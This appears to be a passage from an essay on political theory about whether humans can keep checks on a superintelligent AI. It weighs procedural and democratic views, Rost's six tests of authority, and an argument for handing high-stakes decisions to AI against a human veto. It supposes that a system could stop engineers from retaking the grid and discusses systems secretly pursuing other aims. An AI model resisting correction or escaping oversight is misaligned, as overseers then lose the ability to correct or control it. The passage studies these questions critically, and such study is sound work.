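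Enforcers can be less capable than the party they restrain. A chess arbiter who would lose every game to the world champion can still declare that the champion has run out of time, because the arbiter only has to read the clock. Engineers could enforce the rule about hospitals in the same way, since anyone can see when a hospital has lost power. A rule to "run the grid in the public interest" would be much harder to enforce, because the engineers would have to judge the system's plans.

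To enforce a rule, the engineers must be able to take the grid back as well as detect a breach. According to step 7, a superintelligent system could prevent them from taking it back. If that is true, the procedural view leads to the same conclusion as the democratic one, because a rule does not reliably constrain a system that can defeat it.

A second system could enforce the rule against the first, but then something has to constrain the second. Two systems might restrain each other if neither could overpower the other and they had no reason to cooperate. Residents would still need some assurance that the two would enforce the rule about hospitals and not just protect themselves from each other, because rivalry between the systems would not by itself free residents from their power.

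The procedural view is therefore more permissive than Sparrow's argument only for systems that people can still restrain. On this view, people should give a system no more power than someone else could reliably take back, and should test that ability before handing over the power.

### Limits inside the system

Designers might instead build the limit into the system. A lorry may have a device that stops it from going faster than 90 kilometres an hour, sealed by a mechanic so that the driver cannot adjust it. The device works whatever the driver wants, so the driver is not exercising self-restraint. It is less clear whether an AI system with a built-in limit is restraining itself, because the system being limited also decides what to do.

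Neither view accepts a limit as a check if the system keeps to it only because it wants to. Sparrow thinks that even if a system were certain never to want to harm people, they would probably still be unfree, since it could harm them if it did want to. On this argument, freedom requires a system designed so that it is impossible for it ever to want to act against human interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence, and wonders whether something with such fixed desires would be an agent at all.

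The doubt about agency seems exaggerated. Luck points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. If the system turned out not to be an agent, the power would belong to whoever designed it or could redesign it.

Blunt says that Lovett and List count power as arbitrary unless impartial rules constrain it *externally*. A limit built into a system can still meet the procedural view's standard if other people built it, the system has no way to remove it, and everyone concerned knows about it and has good evidence that it will hold. The system could not drop such a limit, any more than a person can drop the inner compulsion that Pettit treats as an exception.

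Good evidence would be hard to get while nobody can fully explain how these systems work, and a long record of good behaviour would not provide it.

The democratic view also requires that the people affected be able to change the limit. Suppose that in 1900 a government had built a system that could never act against women's interests, as most men then understood them. That system might have kept women out of universities ever since. Sparrow raises the same general danger, that a machine's fixed idea of our interests may differ from ours. People could avoid this danger only if they could revise the system's limits, and a highly capable system might be able to stop them.

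### Six tests of authority

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether a superintelligent system could safely hold a small amount of public power. The system would have a constitutional mandate for one task, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human institutions would decide everything else, could suspend or dissolve the system's role, and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes that the system tries to do its job. Even this cautious arrangement must pass six tests, and failing any one makes it inadequate.

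| Test | What it asks | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | They may be unable to follow the reasons even with full access to them | New theory |
| Accountability | Can others inspect it, make it answer and penalise it? | They cannot evaluate its answers or be sure that penalties will work | Technical progress |
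| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | It would have to accept limits that it could overcome | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Can the people it governs contest and direct what it does? | They may have a legal power to overrule it that they cannot use | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower bodies cannot? | It does almost everything better, so its remit keeps growing | Better institutions |
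| Resilience | Could government cope if it failed? | Too much depends on a single system | Better institutions |

Rost classifies the problems with accountability and corrigibility as contingent, because they depend on the current state of technology. The other four are structural failures, which would arise no matter how anyone built the system.

Better institutions might repair two of these four. Rost suggests a remedy for each of three ways the system's remit could grow. Constitutional limits that are hard to change are meant to stop legislatures from giving it more because its work impressed them. Rules for crises, agreed beforehand, are for cases where it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and people approve afterwards. An independent body would settle boundaries when nobody could say exactly where its task ended. A government could improve resilience by using several systems that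 checked one another.

Human institutions already struggle to keep a higher authority within its remit. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected that a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, dealt with matters better left to member states. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so for lack of political support. The objection may therefore have worked only because the politics favoured it.

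Rost argues that legitimacy and non-domination need new theory because existing theories assume that rulers and ruled think in roughly similar ways. A patient reader can follow even a 200-page judicial opinion, but a superintelligent system might reason in ways that no reader could follow, which is a deeper problem than the opacity of present systems. Rost concedes that if opacity is the only obstacle, better tools might remove it and the problem of legitimacy would become technical.

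The problem with non-domination is that people may not know what to contest. The residents of the mining town could show that the ministry had left a flood defence out of its figures, but if a superintelligent system made a comparable mistake, they might never find it.

Rost suggests that a new theory might replace contestation with structural constraints strong enough to prevent arbitrary interference, no matter how capable the system is. Part of that theory already exists, because the proposal is very close to Lovett's procedural view, which can explain what would make the system's power non-arbitrary. But nobody has a constraint known to hold against a system more capable than the people who check it.

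### Why the checks fail together

In existing institutions, one check can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but its governor still has to testify before legislators, who can see whether inflation is on target. Politicians can also appoint somebody else when the governor's term ends. Rost argues that these checks stop being independent when overseers can no longer evaluate what the party they oversee does. They cannot understand its reasons, judge its testimony or tell whether it deserves a penalty. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination then weaken together, because all three depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate its actions.

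Suppose an auditor, a parliamentary committee and a court would each miss one serious fault in ten. If they work independently, all three will miss the same fault only one time in a thousand. But if they must all rely on the same summary of the system's work, and that summary leaves out one fault in ten, all three will miss those faults. A fourth overseer who read the same summary would miss them too.

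This is the most useful part of the analysis because it also applies to systems far less capable than a superintelligence. It supports using checks that depend on different abilities. An inspector who records whether hospitals have power can catch some failures that an expert on the system's reasoning would miss, and vice versa.

The broader result, that ordinary checks fail across a "radical" gap in ability, is less informative than it looks because it is partly true by definition. Rost calls a gap radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for ordinary checks to work. Rost also answers the charge that tests drawn from democratic theory were bound to condemn the system, pointing out that existing institutions get mixed results on them. Central banks, for example, largely pass the test of accountability. The reply is fair, but it does not establish when a real gap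 becomes radical. That probably varies by task. A mathematician can often check a proof that she could never have found, but an economist may be unable to tell whether a twenty-year plan is good until the twenty years are over.

### Better decisions instead of control

If AI systems will make better decisions than people, keeping people in control could be a mistake. Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He published the essay as a personal guest post while he was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

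The essay sets conditions for handing over power. There must be strong evidence that the systems are not secretly pursuing other aims. They must be good at moral philosophy, willing to change their minds for good reasons, stable in their preferences, and intelligent enough for the decisions they take on. They must also have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company. The essay argues that such systems could be wiser, kinder and faster than any human government.

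Bentham's Bulldog thinks democratic participation plausibly matters only because of the decisions it produces. Voters already leave most decisions to representatives. Few people object that children cannot vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. Even if participation has some value of its own, better decisions might benefit enough beings to outweigh its loss.

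These examples are weaker than they look, because each includes a check on the people who hold power. Voters can dismiss their representatives. Children have legal protection and will get the vote later. Regulators test cancer treatments, and patients can refuse them.

The best reply grants that only the quality of decisions matters, but somebody still has to find out whether the decisions are good, and something has to keep them good. Rost argues that this requires a standard independent of the system, and that if the system is radically more capable than the people checking it, it might be the only one able to judge whether the standard is adequate. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified, but argues that AI may become good at philosophy anyway. In a discussion Forethought published, Fin Moorhouse doubted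 that AI systems could evaluate their own philosophical work as well as the plan requires.

Bentham's Bulldog also opposes a human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. The beginner would make Carlsen play worse. But everyone can see who wins a chess game, and losing one is not a disaster.

Suppose a system makes 99 good decisions and one disastrous one, and human reviewers block ten of the good decisions and have an even chance of blocking the disaster. Their veto is worth having if the disaster would do more than twenty times as much harm as a typical good decision does good. So the reviewers can be much worse judges than the system and still be useful, especially for irreversible decisions. They would be useless if they recognised disasters no better than chance, which is what Rost fears.

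The essay's argument about who should share power is harder for democrats to dismiss. If conscious digital minds come to exist, they may vastly outnumber humans, and keeping all power in human hands would exclude almost everyone. The democratic view seems to support giving them a share, since they would live under human laws, but humans might then become a small permanent minority. A reader commenting on the essay in Forethought's newsletter observed that people might not notice any difference between a single enlightened AI despot and an electorate made up of 99 per cent digital minds. Humans would need firm rights in either case.

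Bentham's Bulldog wants humans to have a legal process for reversing an early transfer of power. This is hard to reconcile with the objection to a veto, because a right to take back control is a veto over the whole arrangement. The right is also useful only while people can exercise it. A country that stopped training engineers because the system ran the grid so well would still have the legal right to take the grid back, but nobody there would know how to run it.
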